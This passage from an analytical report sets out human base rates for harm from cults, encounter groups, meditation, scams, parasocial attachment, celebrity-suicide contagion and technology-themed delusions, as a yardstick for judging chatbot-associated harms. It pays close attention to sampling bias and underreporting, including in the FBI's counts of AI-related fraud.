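Barker describes one of the worst cases, a woman she calls Amy, who went to some yoga classes, moved in with the group that ran them and ended up at its training centre in a remote part of South America. There she fasted, slept little, lived in fear of punishment and suffered sexual abuse that the group presented as a lesson in detachment. She later went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Barker, who has spent much of her career arguing against the idea of brainwashing, thinks Amy changed gradually, as each pressure built on the last. Amy also believed that the group's guru spoke to her in dreams, although he almost certainly didn't know she existed.

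How often members are harmed is much harder to establish. Published estimates range from almost never to almost always, as these studies from Langone's 1993 review show.

| People studied | What the researchers found | Why the sample may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 42 Hare Krishna members in Melbourne | Test scores within the normal range | Current believers, so nobody who had left unhappy |
| 50 members and former members of several groups | No mental illness "in the legal sense" | Many members hoped the results would help their group in court |
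| 66 former Moonies | 89% got something positive from membership, but 53% thought current members should leave | Perhaps the fairest sample here, but it measures opinions |
| More than 400 former members of 48 groups | 14% reported hallucinations and delusions, 21% suicidal or self-destructive tendencies | Deprogrammers had worked on about 70% of them |
| 308 former members of 101 groups | 88% called their group harmful or very harmful, and 11% reported sexual abuse | Found largely through contacts of organisations that criticise cults |

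Studies of current believers tend to report favourable results. Galanter got complete cooperation when he handed out questionnaires at a meeting organised by the Unification Church, and 66% when he later posted them. Another team posted 100 questionnaires to members of various groups and received no replies. The members who cooperate may want to make their group look good. In the study of 50 people, the members had raised scores on the test's Lie scale, which detects attempts to look better than one is.

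Turnover introduces a second bias. Galanter reported that members' well-being improved long after they joined, but Langone quotes a critic who points out that this finding compared 237 established members with nine new recruits from a different study. Since most converts leave within two years, the established members are mostly people whom the life suited. A survey of those who remained could therefore find high well-being even if joining made most people miserable.

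Samples from clinics and worried families are biased in the other direction. Therapists see former members who need therapy, and parents' organisations hear from alarmed parents. In the survey of 48 groups, 44% of the former members came from the Unification Church, which was especially likely to mobilise parents because it recruited students who then dropped out of college. According to Barker, former members who were deprogrammed give considerably harsher accounts than those who left on their own.

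Langone replies that deprogrammers did not necessarily put the complaints into people's heads. The people a group hurt most may be the most likely to seek help, and counselling may let them recognise that the group exploited them. His own survey partly supports him. Deprogrammers had handled only 13% of the sample, but 88% called their groups harmful, so deprogramming can't explain most of the complaints. But the sample is far from representative, because he found people through others who already knew organisations like his.

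The same survey suggests how much this could matter. Two-thirds of the 308 respondents knew other former members who had never sought help, about 5,500 in total. If those were all different people and all of them were fine, the rate of harm in the combined group would be just under 5%. If they had fared as badly as the respondents, it would be 88%. Langone's respondents mostly believed that the former members they knew had struggled too, though a quarter were unsure. On this evidence, almost any figure between 5% and 88% is defensible.

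Surveys are of no use for measuring the most extreme harm that some groups cause. In November 1978 more than 900 followers of Jim Jones, leader of the Peoples Temple, died by suicide and murder at Jonestown in Guyana. Nearly 300 of them were under 17. Langone estimates that at least four million Americans had been involved with cultic groups by the early 1990s. Dividing the Jonestown deaths by that estimate gives about 23 deaths per 100,000 people involved, nearly all of them from one group on one day. A base rate from any ordinary year would not have included these deaths. Professional cult monitors also missed the danger, since their literature had not featured the Peoples Temple before 1978.

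### Encounter groups and large-group trainings

Barker's 1986 review distinguishes movements that expect total commitment from those whose members are closer to customers, such as est and Transcendental Meditation. These customers pay for a course, go home and perhaps come back for another, so they resemble chatbot users more than commune members do. One kind of course also has a usable casualty rate.

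In encounter groups, which were popular in the 1960s and 1970s, a dozen or so people, usually strangers, met with a leader to speak frankly and express strong feelings. For their 1973 book *Encounter Groups: First Facts*, Lieberman, Yalom and Miles placed about 200 Stanford students in groups that met for about 30 hours, under leaders who used different methods. They looked for casualties, people who had suffered lasting psychological harm that the group seemed to have caused, by following up the students for months and asking them which other members had been hurt. They found 16, about 8% of those who started. The casualties were concentrated in groups whose leaders were aggressive, charismatic and intrusive. Other members were better than the leaders at noticing them.

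This figure is more reliable than any from the research on cults, because the researchers knew how many people had started and checked on them afterwards. But the students were young volunteers at one university, and 16 cases are too few to give a precise rate. Deciding that a group caused someone's decline also takes judgement, because some students would have declined without the group.

Est, short for Erhard Seminars Training, put about 250 people in a hotel ballroom for two long weekends with a confrontational trainer and few breaks. In 1977 the psychiatrists Glass, Kirsch and Parris described five patients who had become psychotic after taking the course, with symptoms including grandiosity, paranoia and delusions. Only one had a psychiatric history. The five cases are enough to suspect the training, but they can't be used to estimate how often it caused psychosis. Tens of thousands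 of people had taken the course, a few of whom would have become psychotic that year anyway, and nobody knows how many other casualties went to other doctors. The first accounts of AI-associated delusions closely resemble these reports and have the same weakness.

Controlled studies of large-group trainings have been reassuring. In the best-known one, Fisher and colleagues (1989) compared people who took the Forum, the successor to est, with similar people who had not, and found hardly any lasting psychological effect, good or bad. But the study was far too small to detect rare breakdowns. If 100 people take a course and none of them breaks down, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 breakdowns per 100,000 participants. The Forum results are therefore compatible with the reports of five psychotic patients.

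A therapy group can also become much like a cult. Langone cites Knight's study of former members of the Center for Feeling Therapy, a psychotherapy community. Of these former members, 86% felt that the center had harmed them, 78% had been hit at least occasionally in therapy sessions, and a quarter said they had had sex with a therapist. Knight looked for 60 former members but could trace only 20, and Langone suspects that the most distressed are the hardest to find.

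### Meditation and self-help books

Meditation is probably harmless for most people. But Langone describes a 1971 survey of 2,000 members of Transcendental Meditation in which some reported anxiety, confusion, frustration and depression. People who had quit reported fewer problems than experienced meditators, and complaints increased with the length of time someone had practised. One would expect the opposite if unhappy people simply left. Long practice may do harm, but it may also be that troubled people keep meditating because they are troubled, or that more years leave more time for something to go wrong.

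Later research shows how much the rate depends on how researchers ask. In a 2020 review of 83 meditation studies, Farias and colleagues estimated the overall prevalence of adverse effects at about 8%, with anxiety and depression the most common. The rate was 3.7% in experiments and 33% in observational studies. Many experiments record only the problems that participants volunteer, while a survey about bad experiences asks everyone directly and may attract people who have had one. The 8% combines results from these very different methods. It matches the figure for encounter groups only by coincidence, because many of the meditation studies would count a single afternoon of anxiety, while Lieberman, Yalom and Miles counted only lasting harm.

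There is little evidence on how often self-help books harm readers. Publishers count sales, but nobody follows up the readers, and someone who gets worse is unlikely to blame the book. Most trials test structured workbooks for problems such as mild depression, often with some professional support, and seldom check carefully for harm. They provide little evidence about books that promise wealth or hidden powers. In a 2009 experiment relevant to flattery, Wood, Perunovic and Lee asked people to repeat "I'm a lovable person" to themselves. Those with low self-esteem felt worse afterwards, and those with high self-esteem felt slightly better. The experiment only measured changes in mood over a few minutes, and no study has measured the rate of delusion or serious illness among readers, or among viewers of the affirmation videos that Masley mentions.

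### Which rates belong beside a rate per chatbot user

Suppose that one in ten people who joined the Unification Church in Britain suffered lasting harm. This figure is invented, because the real rate can't be estimated from the surveys. Among guests at the workshops Barker studied, 10 in every 1,000 would then have been harmed, or 1%. Centres had at least eight visitors for each workshop guest, so the rate among visitors would be at most about 0.13%. A critic could therefore quote 10% and a defender 0.13% for the same ten people.

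Most chatbot users are closer to the visitors than to the members. They use the chatbot for things like recipes or emails and never discuss the nature of reality with it. People who spend whole nights in intimate conversation with a chatbot are more like the workshop guests, and people who have rearranged their lives around one are more like the members.

| Group | Rate | Fair comparison for chatbots |
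|---|---|---|
| **Per person contacted** | | |
| Students whom a recruiter had approached | 3% said they were in a cult | None, because the definition of a cult was too loose |
| Visitors to a Unification Church centre | Under 0.5% were members two years later | Share of all users who become deeply and lastingly absorbed |
| **Per attender** | | |
| Workshop guests in the United States (Galanter) | 9% joined | Share of intensive users who become absorbed |
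| Workshop guests in London (Barker) | 10% joined, about 4% were members two years later | The same, with a two-year follow-up |
| Students in encounter groups | About 8% suffered lasting harm | Lasting harm among intensive users, if researchers look for it as actively |
| Participants in meditation experiments | 3.7% had an adverse effect | Only a study of chatbots that counts equally mild effects |
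| **Per member** | | |
| Former cult members in the survey of 48 groups | 14% reported hallucinations and delusions | None, except perhaps members of a support group for former heavy users |

Only the encounter-group study combines a known number of participants, an active search for casualties and an outcome as serious as the ones that worry people about chatbots. Its 8% casualty rate can't be compared directly with a rate for all chatbot users. If one user in 1,000 talked to a chatbot with the intensity of an encounter group, and 8% of those people came to lasting harm, the rate across all users would be 8 per 100,000. Chatbots would then look a thousand times safer than encounter groups, even though they were equally dangerous to people who used them that intensely. The membership rates are safer to use for the early stages, as long as joining isn't counted as harm. Some people left the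 Moonies with good memories, and a workshop guest can be harmed without joining. Human workshops also need members to accompany guests, which limits how many people one leader can reach, so even the same rate of harm per person would not mean the same number of casualties.

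## Human base rates: scams

Fraud is better documented than cults are. Victims can usually say how much money they lost and when, and two American agencies publish large collections of complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, runs Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints from the public, companies and other agencies. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the FBI's website for reporting online crime. For 2025, the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. Adding the two would count many victims twice, because Consumer Sentinel includes complaints from the IC3. The FBI's total also covers businesses and some crimes other than fraud, such as data theft.

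### From first message to lost savings

The money that people lose to scams depends on how many attempts reach them, how many they answer, how often an answer leads to a payment, and how large the payment is:

Expected loss = attempts × chance of replying × chance of paying after a reply × average payment

AI could change any of these, and not always in the same direction. If fraudsters sent ten times as many messages, for instance, people might learn to ignore more of them.

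Nearly 75% of Americans have been the target of an attempted online scam, according to a congressional report summarised in FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*, though that figure may cover a lifetime. *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults* (Teaster, Roberto and colleagues, 2021) covers a much shorter period. It reports a survey of 997 people aged 60 and over in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, 57% of whom had already encountered a scam attempt about the virus. The respondents were volunteers from university research registries, and 93% were White, so the rate for older Americans in general could differ.

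Most of those respondents ignored the attempt, but people may forget that they replied or not want to admit it. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* avoids this problem with an experiment in which researchers contacted 644 older people in the name of an invented government agency. About 69% did not engage, 15% engaged but were suspicious, and 16% engaged without any sign of suspicion. The researchers took no money, so the experiment can't show how many people would have paid.

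Payment is the hardest stage to measure. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, cites 469,597 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over. About 123,000 of these (26%) included a loss. The chance that someone pays after a scammer contacts them must be far lower, since people who delete a suspicious message seldom report it.

Losses vary widely. Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026) reports that most losses in this age group were under $1,000, but the average was about $24,000. The average is so high because the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). These 6,769 people lost an average of about $310,000. A thousand more victims like them would add about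 $310 million to the national total, while a thousand more who each lost under $1,000 would add less than $1 million. A study that counts victims and a study that counts dollars could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI has made fraud worse.

### Why complaint totals and surveys disagree

The United States has about 83 million people aged 60 and over, so the 123,000 who reported a loss are 0.15% of them. *Prevalence of financial fraud and scams among older adults* (Burnes, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 survey studies with 41,711 participants and estimated that 5.4% of older adults fall victim each year, 36 times the reported rate. The estimate covers only people who live at home and have no cognitive impairment, so the rate among all older people may be higher.

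Two corrections close most of the gap. Only 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave the person's age, and if the other reports came from a similar mix of people, the number of older people reporting a loss rises to about 267,000. The second correction is for victims who don't complain. The FTC cites a survey in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Dividing 267,000 by 0.048 gives about 5.6 million victims, or 6.7% of older Americans.

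That is close to 5.4%, but partly by luck. The 4.8% describes victims of all ages, and the studies that Burnes and colleagues combined are at least eight years older than the complaints. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) puts the reporting rate between 2% and 6.7%, which would mean that between 5% and 16% of older Americans lose money.

Surveys also disagree with one another. In the data of Burnes and colleagues, studies that asked about specific kinds of fraud found a rate of 7.1%, and studies that asked one general question found 3.6%. The rate over periods of up to five years was 5.6%, hardly higher than the one-year rate of 5.4%. If 5.4% of people fell victim each year, whether or not they had before, 24% would have done so at least once after five years. The same people may lose money repeatedly, or many may forget, but the one-year and five-year studies also asked different people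 different questions.

The definition of fraud affects the base rate even more. The National Institute of Justice's *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* uses a 2017 government survey that found that 1.25% of American adults had been victims of financial fraud within a year. The FTC's own survey for 2017 found 15.9%, partly because it included things like worthless weight-loss products and unauthorised bills. In *Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, nearly 5% of respondents had encountered at least one form of investment fraud in the previous five years and 4% a prize or lottery fraud, but 30% said that someone had used or tried to use their accounts without permission. Including that last group would make the base rate several times higher without adding anyone who had believed a fraudster's story. Only cases in which someone deceived the victim are relevant to a comparison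 with AI manipulation.

Correcting for underreporting is harder for the amount of money lost than for the number of victims, because the total depends heavily on a few people with large losses. Older Americans reported losing $3 billion in 2025. Adjusting for reports that give no age raises this to $6.5 billion. If victims report 6.7% of losses of every size, the true total is $97 billion. But people who lose their life savings may be much more likely to go to the authorities than people who lose $50. If everyone who lost $100,000 or more reported it, and the 6.7% applied only to smaller losses, the total would be $34 billion.

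The FTC's own range for older Americans' losses, from $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, is wider still. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that under-reporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood". Averaged across the whole age group, the losses are between $160 and $1,440 per person per year. If AI added $100 per person, the increase would be very large relative to the lower figure but easy to miss if the higher one were correct.

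### People who were targeted and paid

Complaint records include many people who recognised a scam and reported it without losing anything. DeLiema and Witt (2022), in *Risk Factors and Impact of Financial Fraud on Older Adults*, used FTC data to compare them with people who lost money. People in disadvantaged neighbourhoods were more likely to have lost money, as were Black and Hispanic people. Older people were less likely to have lost money than people aged 30 and under, but when they did, they lost hundreds of dollars more on average. Their greater savings may explain some of this. Older people may also be readier to report failed attempts, which would make them seem better at resisting scams than they are. But *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a review of earlier research, notes that survey data do not support the common belief that older people are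 especially likely to be victims.

Isolation probably makes people more vulnerable to scams. In *Exposed to Scams* (2019), DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. Of these, 47% had rejected it at once, 30% had engaged without losing money and 23% had lost money. Those who lost money tended to be lonelier and were less likely to have had someone to discuss the offer with. People who had already heard of that type of scam were more likely to reject it. An estimate of marginal risk has to allow for existing defences, such as a friend who says "that sounds like a scam". A chatbot might sometimes take the friend's place, which could strengthen or weaken this defence.

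In a 2013 analysis of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, Lichtenberg and colleagues found that 14% of those who were most depressed and had the least satisfying social lives reported being defrauded in the previous five years, compared with 4% of everyone else. The survey measured everything at the same time, so losing savings to fraud may have made people depressed and withdrawn.

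Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this problem in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*. They compared people's 2018 scores on a scale of perceived financial vulnerability with whether they reported fraud in 2022. Higher scores were associated with greater odds of fraud (odds ratio 1.62). The 2022 question covered five years, so a few of the frauds may have happened before the 2018 measurement. None of these traits identifies victims reliably, and *Financial Fraud among Older Americans* found few risk factors that held consistently across types of fraud.

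Someone who has paid once is also more likely to hear from other fraudsters. In 2025, the FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, which promise to get a victim's stolen money back. Losses came to $1.4 billion, although this may include some money lost in the original scams. In the FTC's 2017 survey, about 40 million victims accounted for nearly 62 million incidents. Repeat victimisation affects the displacement share. If a man who has already sent money to three fraudsters then pays a fourth who uses AI, one without AI might well have succeeded too. The loss is more likely to be added harm when a cautious woman who has never lost money to a scam wires her savings because a cloned voice sounds exactly like her son.

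### Losses before and after chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so nearly all the losses in the first three rows of this table came before capable chatbots were widely available.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change | Losses reported to the FTC by people aged 60 and over | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | $0.6 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | $1.0 billion | +67% |
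| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | $1.6 billion | +60% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | $1.9 billion | +19% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | $2.4 billion | +26% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | $3.0 billion | +25% |

Whether losses appear to have grown faster after chatbots arrived depends on the measure. Growth was faster before chatbots in percentage terms, but the FBI total rose by more in dollars afterwards, by $8.4 billion in the two years to 2025 compared with $6.1 billion in the two years to 2022. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because nobody knows how quickly losses would have grown after 2022 without it. The pandemic years may also be a poor guide to the normal trend.

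Surveys show that fraud was spreading well before chatbots. Leguizamon and colleagues found that the share of older Americans reporting fraud rose from 5.0% in 2008 to 10.2% in 2022. The survey question covered the previous five years, so almost all the frauds in the 2022 figure must have happened before ChatGPT existed.

Complaints to the FBI rose by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, while losses rose fivefold. The FTC attributes most of the growth in its own figures to losses of $100,000 or more. The number of older Americans reporting a loss of that size rose from 1,136 to 6,769. But in investment fraud, the costliest category, FBI complaints rose from 39,570 in 2023 to 72,984 in 2025, while the average loss stayed close to $117,000. One would expect this pattern if fraudsters were holding more conversations, whether they used AI or hired more staff.

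Romance fraud should suit chatbots because it consists largely of affectionate messages. Complaints about it rose only from 17,823 in 2023 to 17,910 in 2024, then by 29% in 2025. Fraudsters may have needed time to adopt the technology, or complaints may have risen for some other reason. Complaints about government impersonation also rose in 2025, almost doubling.

There are several other reasons why losses could have risen without AI.

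- *Payment methods.* More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency. A victim can send it abroad without a bank clerk asking questions, and it is very difficult to get back.
- *Organised labour.* The FBI blames most cryptocurrency investment fraud on criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. These compounds hold many long conversations at once even without AI.
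- *Contact through social media.* The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) compares 2025 with 2020, so part of this increase came before chatbots.
- *Reporting.* Consumer Sentinel gained 70 data sources in 2025, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). In 2024 the number of fraud reports stayed about the same, but the FTC found that the share with a loss jumped from 27% to 38%. Fraudsters may have become that much more successful in a year, or a different mix of people and organisations may have sent in reports.

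An analyst can't isolate AI's contribution by subtracting these influences, because they overlap. A compound might use a language model to write messages, social media to find victims and cryptocurrency to collect the money. If a particular theft required all three, removing any one would have prevented it, and an analyst who attributed the full loss to each would count it three times.

### How the FBI decides that AI was involved

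The FBI's report for 2025 is the first to count AI-related complaints. It lists 22,364 (2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4% of all losses). A complaint counts as "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has established that the fraudster used AI. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but they mostly have to rely on what the victim noticed and wrote down.

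Counting complaints that mention AI misses many cases, because victims usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote a message. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost. The count can also include scams that didn't use AI. The FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about money-making AI products. A victim who paid for a non-existent "AI trading system" would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if the fraudster wrote every message by hand. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the $893 million isn't a reliable minimum.

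The differences in average loss also more probably reflect which victims think of mentioning AI than any effect of AI itself. Investment-fraud complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $145,000, against $118,500 for all investment fraud. For romance fraud, the averages are about $30,400 with a mention of AI and $40,100 overall. If AI caused these differences, it would be increasing losses from investment fraud and reducing losses from romance fraud. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, covering only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

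Larger estimates can have the same problems. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025. Its estimate for all online scams and crimes is about 7.1 times the FBI's total, and multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion. The AI estimate therefore seems to depend on the same label, and on the assumption that victims who mention AI report their losses at the same rate as everyone else. Even a perfect label would not distinguish harm that AI added from harm that would have happened without it.

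### Money, motive and labour

Despite these problems, scams are the easiest of the human comparisons to measure. The harm is largely financial, so researchers can add it up without agreeing on a diagnosis. They can also measure intensified harm as the difference between a smaller loss and a larger one. Dollar totals leave out the grief of someone who discovers that the person they loved never existed, and they don't show that a $5,000 loss can ruin one household and barely affect another.

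The offender's motive also makes it easier to imagine what would have happened without AI, because a fraudster who wants money would probably have tried to get it anyway.

Fraud also involves identifiable work, such as finding potential victims, writing to them and keeping the conversation going for weeks. Researchers can compare a person and a model at the same task, as Gressel and colleagues did in an experiment on romance scams, and can compare what the work cost before with what it costs now. If a scam compound replaces its writers with software and defrauds the same people of the same amounts, the victims' losses are displaced harm. The trafficked workers might even be better off if the compound let them go. If the software lets the compound reach people it never had the staff to contact, some of the new losses are added harm.

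Averted harm remains almost invisible in these records, because someone whom a chatbot warns in time has no loss to report.

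## Human base rates: one-sided attachment to media figures

A television presenter can win the affection of a million people without knowing they exist, whereas a fraudster has to write to each victim. *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (Horton and Wohl, 1956) introduced the term parasocial interaction for the imaginary exchange between a programme's host and the audience at home. It drew on observation of radio and television personalities, not experiments. SIUE AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction* gives the example of someone who talks back to a nightly news anchor, misses him when he is on holiday, trusts him more than a stranger and may grieve when he retires.

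Researchers now distinguish the feeling of interacting with a media figure during a programme from a parasocial relationship, a bond that lasts after the viewer stops watching. The two are only moderately correlated, so measuring one gives only a rough estimate of the other.

### Measuring the attachment

Researchers measure one-sided attachment to media figures with questionnaires. People taking the Parasocial Interaction Scale, which dates from 1985, rate how much they agree with statements about, for example, missing their favourite newscaster when he or she is away. The newer Multidimensional Measure of Parasocial Relationships has 18 items on feelings, behaviour, thoughts and decisions. Neither has a score at which attachment becomes a disorder, and most people who have a favourite presenter would agree with at least one item. Any figure for how common attachment is therefore depends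 on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

Strong one-sided attachment to a media figure is called celebrity worship. The Celebrity Attitude Scale, from 2002, ranges from enjoying gossip about a star to feeling that the star is a soulmate to being willing to break the law if the star asked. In 2003, newspapers reported that about a third of people had "celebrity worship syndrome". This is not a recognised diagnosis, and most of that third were at the mildest level. Studies of celebrity worship have often relied on students and other volunteers, and they don't provide a base rate for the severe form to compare with the 8% casualty rate in encounter groups.

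### Loneliness, persuasion and mental health

On average, attachment to media figures seems to accompany human relationships rather than replace them. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020), in *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, combined 120 studies from four decades and found no significant link between social deficits and parasocial relationships. This is evidence against the popular explanation that lonely people use presenters and film stars as a substitute for friends. They also found that factors that help people make friends, such as similarity, are associated with parasocial attachment.

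Two effects could cancel out in the average if loneliness drives some people towards a presenter who then makes them less lonely. *Feeling better* (Stein et al.) points out that the same meta-analysis found a strong association with more immediate social needs. Someone with plenty of friends may still want a familiar voice on an evening alone. A minority may also have given up on other people, but they would barely affect a correlation across whole samples.

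Tukachinsky and colleagues also found that attachment correlates strongly with persuasion. This matters for manipulation because a trusted figure can change minds without offering better reasons. But people also become attached to figures they already agree with, which would account for some of the correlation.

The most recent evidence on mental health is about social media influencers. Li, Liu and Liu (2026) combined 17 studies in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes* and reported correlations, which range from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship.

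| Outcome | Correlation with attachment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All positive outcomes | 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.55 |
| All negative outcomes | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Problematic social media use | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Psychological distress | 0.17 | −0.11 to 0.43 |

These correlations are modest. If both scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that someone with above-average attachment had a 58% chance of an above-average score on the negative outcome, compared with 42% for everyone else. The clearest link to a negative outcome is the least surprising, since people who love a YouTuber will spend a lot of time on YouTube. The interval for distress includes zero.

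Nearly all the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether attachment affects mental health or the reverse. The review's most worrying figure, a correlation of 0.44 among adolescents, combines only three results, which appear to come from a single Spanish survey of 800 children aged 8 to 16. That survey measured only bad outcomes, so it can't show that adolescents are more sensitive than adults to both good and bad effects.

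### Suicide after coverage of celebrity deaths

The best evidence that one-way media can do serious harm comes from suicides. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported a spate of suicides among young men who had read the novel, in which the hero kills himself. Researchers use the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides that follows a media portrayal of suicide.

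*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news coverage, over at most two months of follow-up. In 14 studies of celebrity suicides, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) over a typical period of 28 days. When coverage reported the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide had no detectable effect.

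Researchers can't randomly assign who hears about a celebrity's death, so these estimates depend on predicting how many people would have died by suicide without the coverage. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, fitted a statistical model to American suicides from January 1999 to July 2014, just before the actor died. The model predicted 16,849 suicides for August to December 2014. The actual number was 18,690, which is 1,841 or 10.9% more than predicted. The paper gives 9.85% because it divides the excess by the observed number. In the same test on the end of 2013, the predictions fitted the data well.

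Deaths by the method Williams had used rose by 32.3%, and deaths by other methods rose by 3.1%. If some of those deaths were displaced harm, meaning that people who were going to die anyway had only changed their method, deaths by other methods would have fallen. Suicides also did not dip later, as they should have if the coverage had brought forward deaths that would have happened a few months afterward. They stayed close to the top of the predicted range throughout 2015. A single death is unlikely to have kept the rate up for well over a year, so part of the excess may be an upward trend that the model missed.

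Selection may inflate the estimates too. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* warns that researchers may pick celebrities whose deaths already seemed to have had an effect. The review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* reports that a Japanese study of 109 celebrity suicides found an immediate rise in suicides of only 4.7%. In South Korea, *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found a rise of 16.4% within a day of the reports. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Three of their 14 studies were about Williams, and keeping only one of them reduced the estimate from 13% to 10%.

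In their data, the rise was 17% in studies of a single celebrity and 8% in studies of several. It was also 17% for entertainers and 8% for other celebrities. People may identify more with entertainers, which would make attachment part of the cause. But the studies of a single celebrity were often about entertainers, so the difference could equally come from researchers choosing striking cases.

Williams's death had no clear effect on suicides in England and Wales. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, counted 2,051 suicides over the same five months, when 1,949 were predicted. The 5% difference could be due to chance. They suggest that he was less popular there (*Mrs Doubtfire* took $0.55 per head in the UK and $0.84 in the United States and Canada), that British reporting was more restrained, or that support for middle-aged men was better,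 but they have no direct evidence for any of these explanations. With so few deaths a month, the study could also have missed a small effect.

A rise in suicides after celebrity deaths is still by far the most likely reading of the evidence as a whole, though 13% is probably too high for a typical celebrity. But the studies measured coverage, not attachment, and nobody knows whether the people who died by suicide had followed the news or cared about the star. Media stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis can also prevent suicides, which Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) describe as the Papageno effect in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*.

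The American excess came to about six deaths per million people. Nobody could have found it by examining individual deaths, and researchers could detect it only because the coverage began on a known day. Chatbot use spread over several years, so an effect of the same size would be much harder to find in national statistics.

### Radio, television and the internet in delusions

Machines have featured in delusions for at least two centuries. In 1810 John Haslam, a London apothecary, described James Tilly Matthews, who believed his enemies were controlling him with an "air loom" that used magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who attributed their thoughts and movements to "influencing machines" built from the technology of the day. The 2026 review *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* traces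 such delusions up to those about the internet, which had appeared in case reports by the late 1990s.

The review also cites Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, in which delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived. It cites American records from 1913 to 1999 as well, in which delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar increased. Psychiatrists call this pathoplasticity, meaning that culture shapes the content of an illness that has other causes.

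The air loom is the clearest example because nobody ever built one, and Matthews's delusion drew on the science of his time. Early reports of internet delusions suggest something similar. According to *Ever-present threats from information technology*, the most common theme was control by the internet, and almost all the reported patients were relatively unfamiliar with it. Some researchers thought this unfamiliarity contributed to the delusions.

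This supports the sceptics' claim that chatbots only supply new content for an old illness, but less firmly than it might seem, because psychiatric records cover only people who were already patients. If 30% of patients in 1900 believed that the devil controlled them, and 30% in 1960 believed that the television did, the content would have changed completely, but these percentages would be the same whether the number of patients had stayed level or doubled. To show that technology added no cases, researchers would need the rate of new psychosis in the whole population, adjusted for changes in diagnosis and access to hospitals.

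If feelings of being controlled became more common among the Slovenian patients, broadcasting may have changed the kind of delusion they had as well as its subject. The patients with delusions about the internet feared something they hardly used, so their cases are a poor guide to what hundreds of hours with a chatbot might do.

### QAnon and the counting problem

Widely shared beliefs are exempt from the definition of a delusion, which makes it even harder to compare delusions across media. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory that spread through sites such as 4chan and Facebook. In its most common version, liberal elites molest children to extract an immortality serum from their blood, and Donald Trump is secretly fighting them. In a March 2021 poll by the Public Religion Research Institute, 15% of Americans agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, the media and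 finance. Some probably meant only that they dislike politicians, but even a tenth of that share would be nearly four million adults, none of whom would count as psychotic for that belief alone.

Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that psychiatrists never invented a "social media psychosis" to cover QAnon. If one man had developed the same story alone with a chatbot, his family might well have taken him to a psychiatrist, and he would be counted as an AI-linked case.

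In an invented example, 1,000 people go looking for the hidden truth about the world every year. On a forum, they all come to believe in the same secret cabal, and psychiatrists diagnose a delusion in ten who have other symptoms. If the same people use chatbots instead, they come to believe 1,000 different things, and psychiatrists diagnose 100 of them, including the original ten. The displacement share is 0.1 if we count diagnoses, because AI has added 90 cases, but 1 if we count people with false beliefs, because AI has added none.

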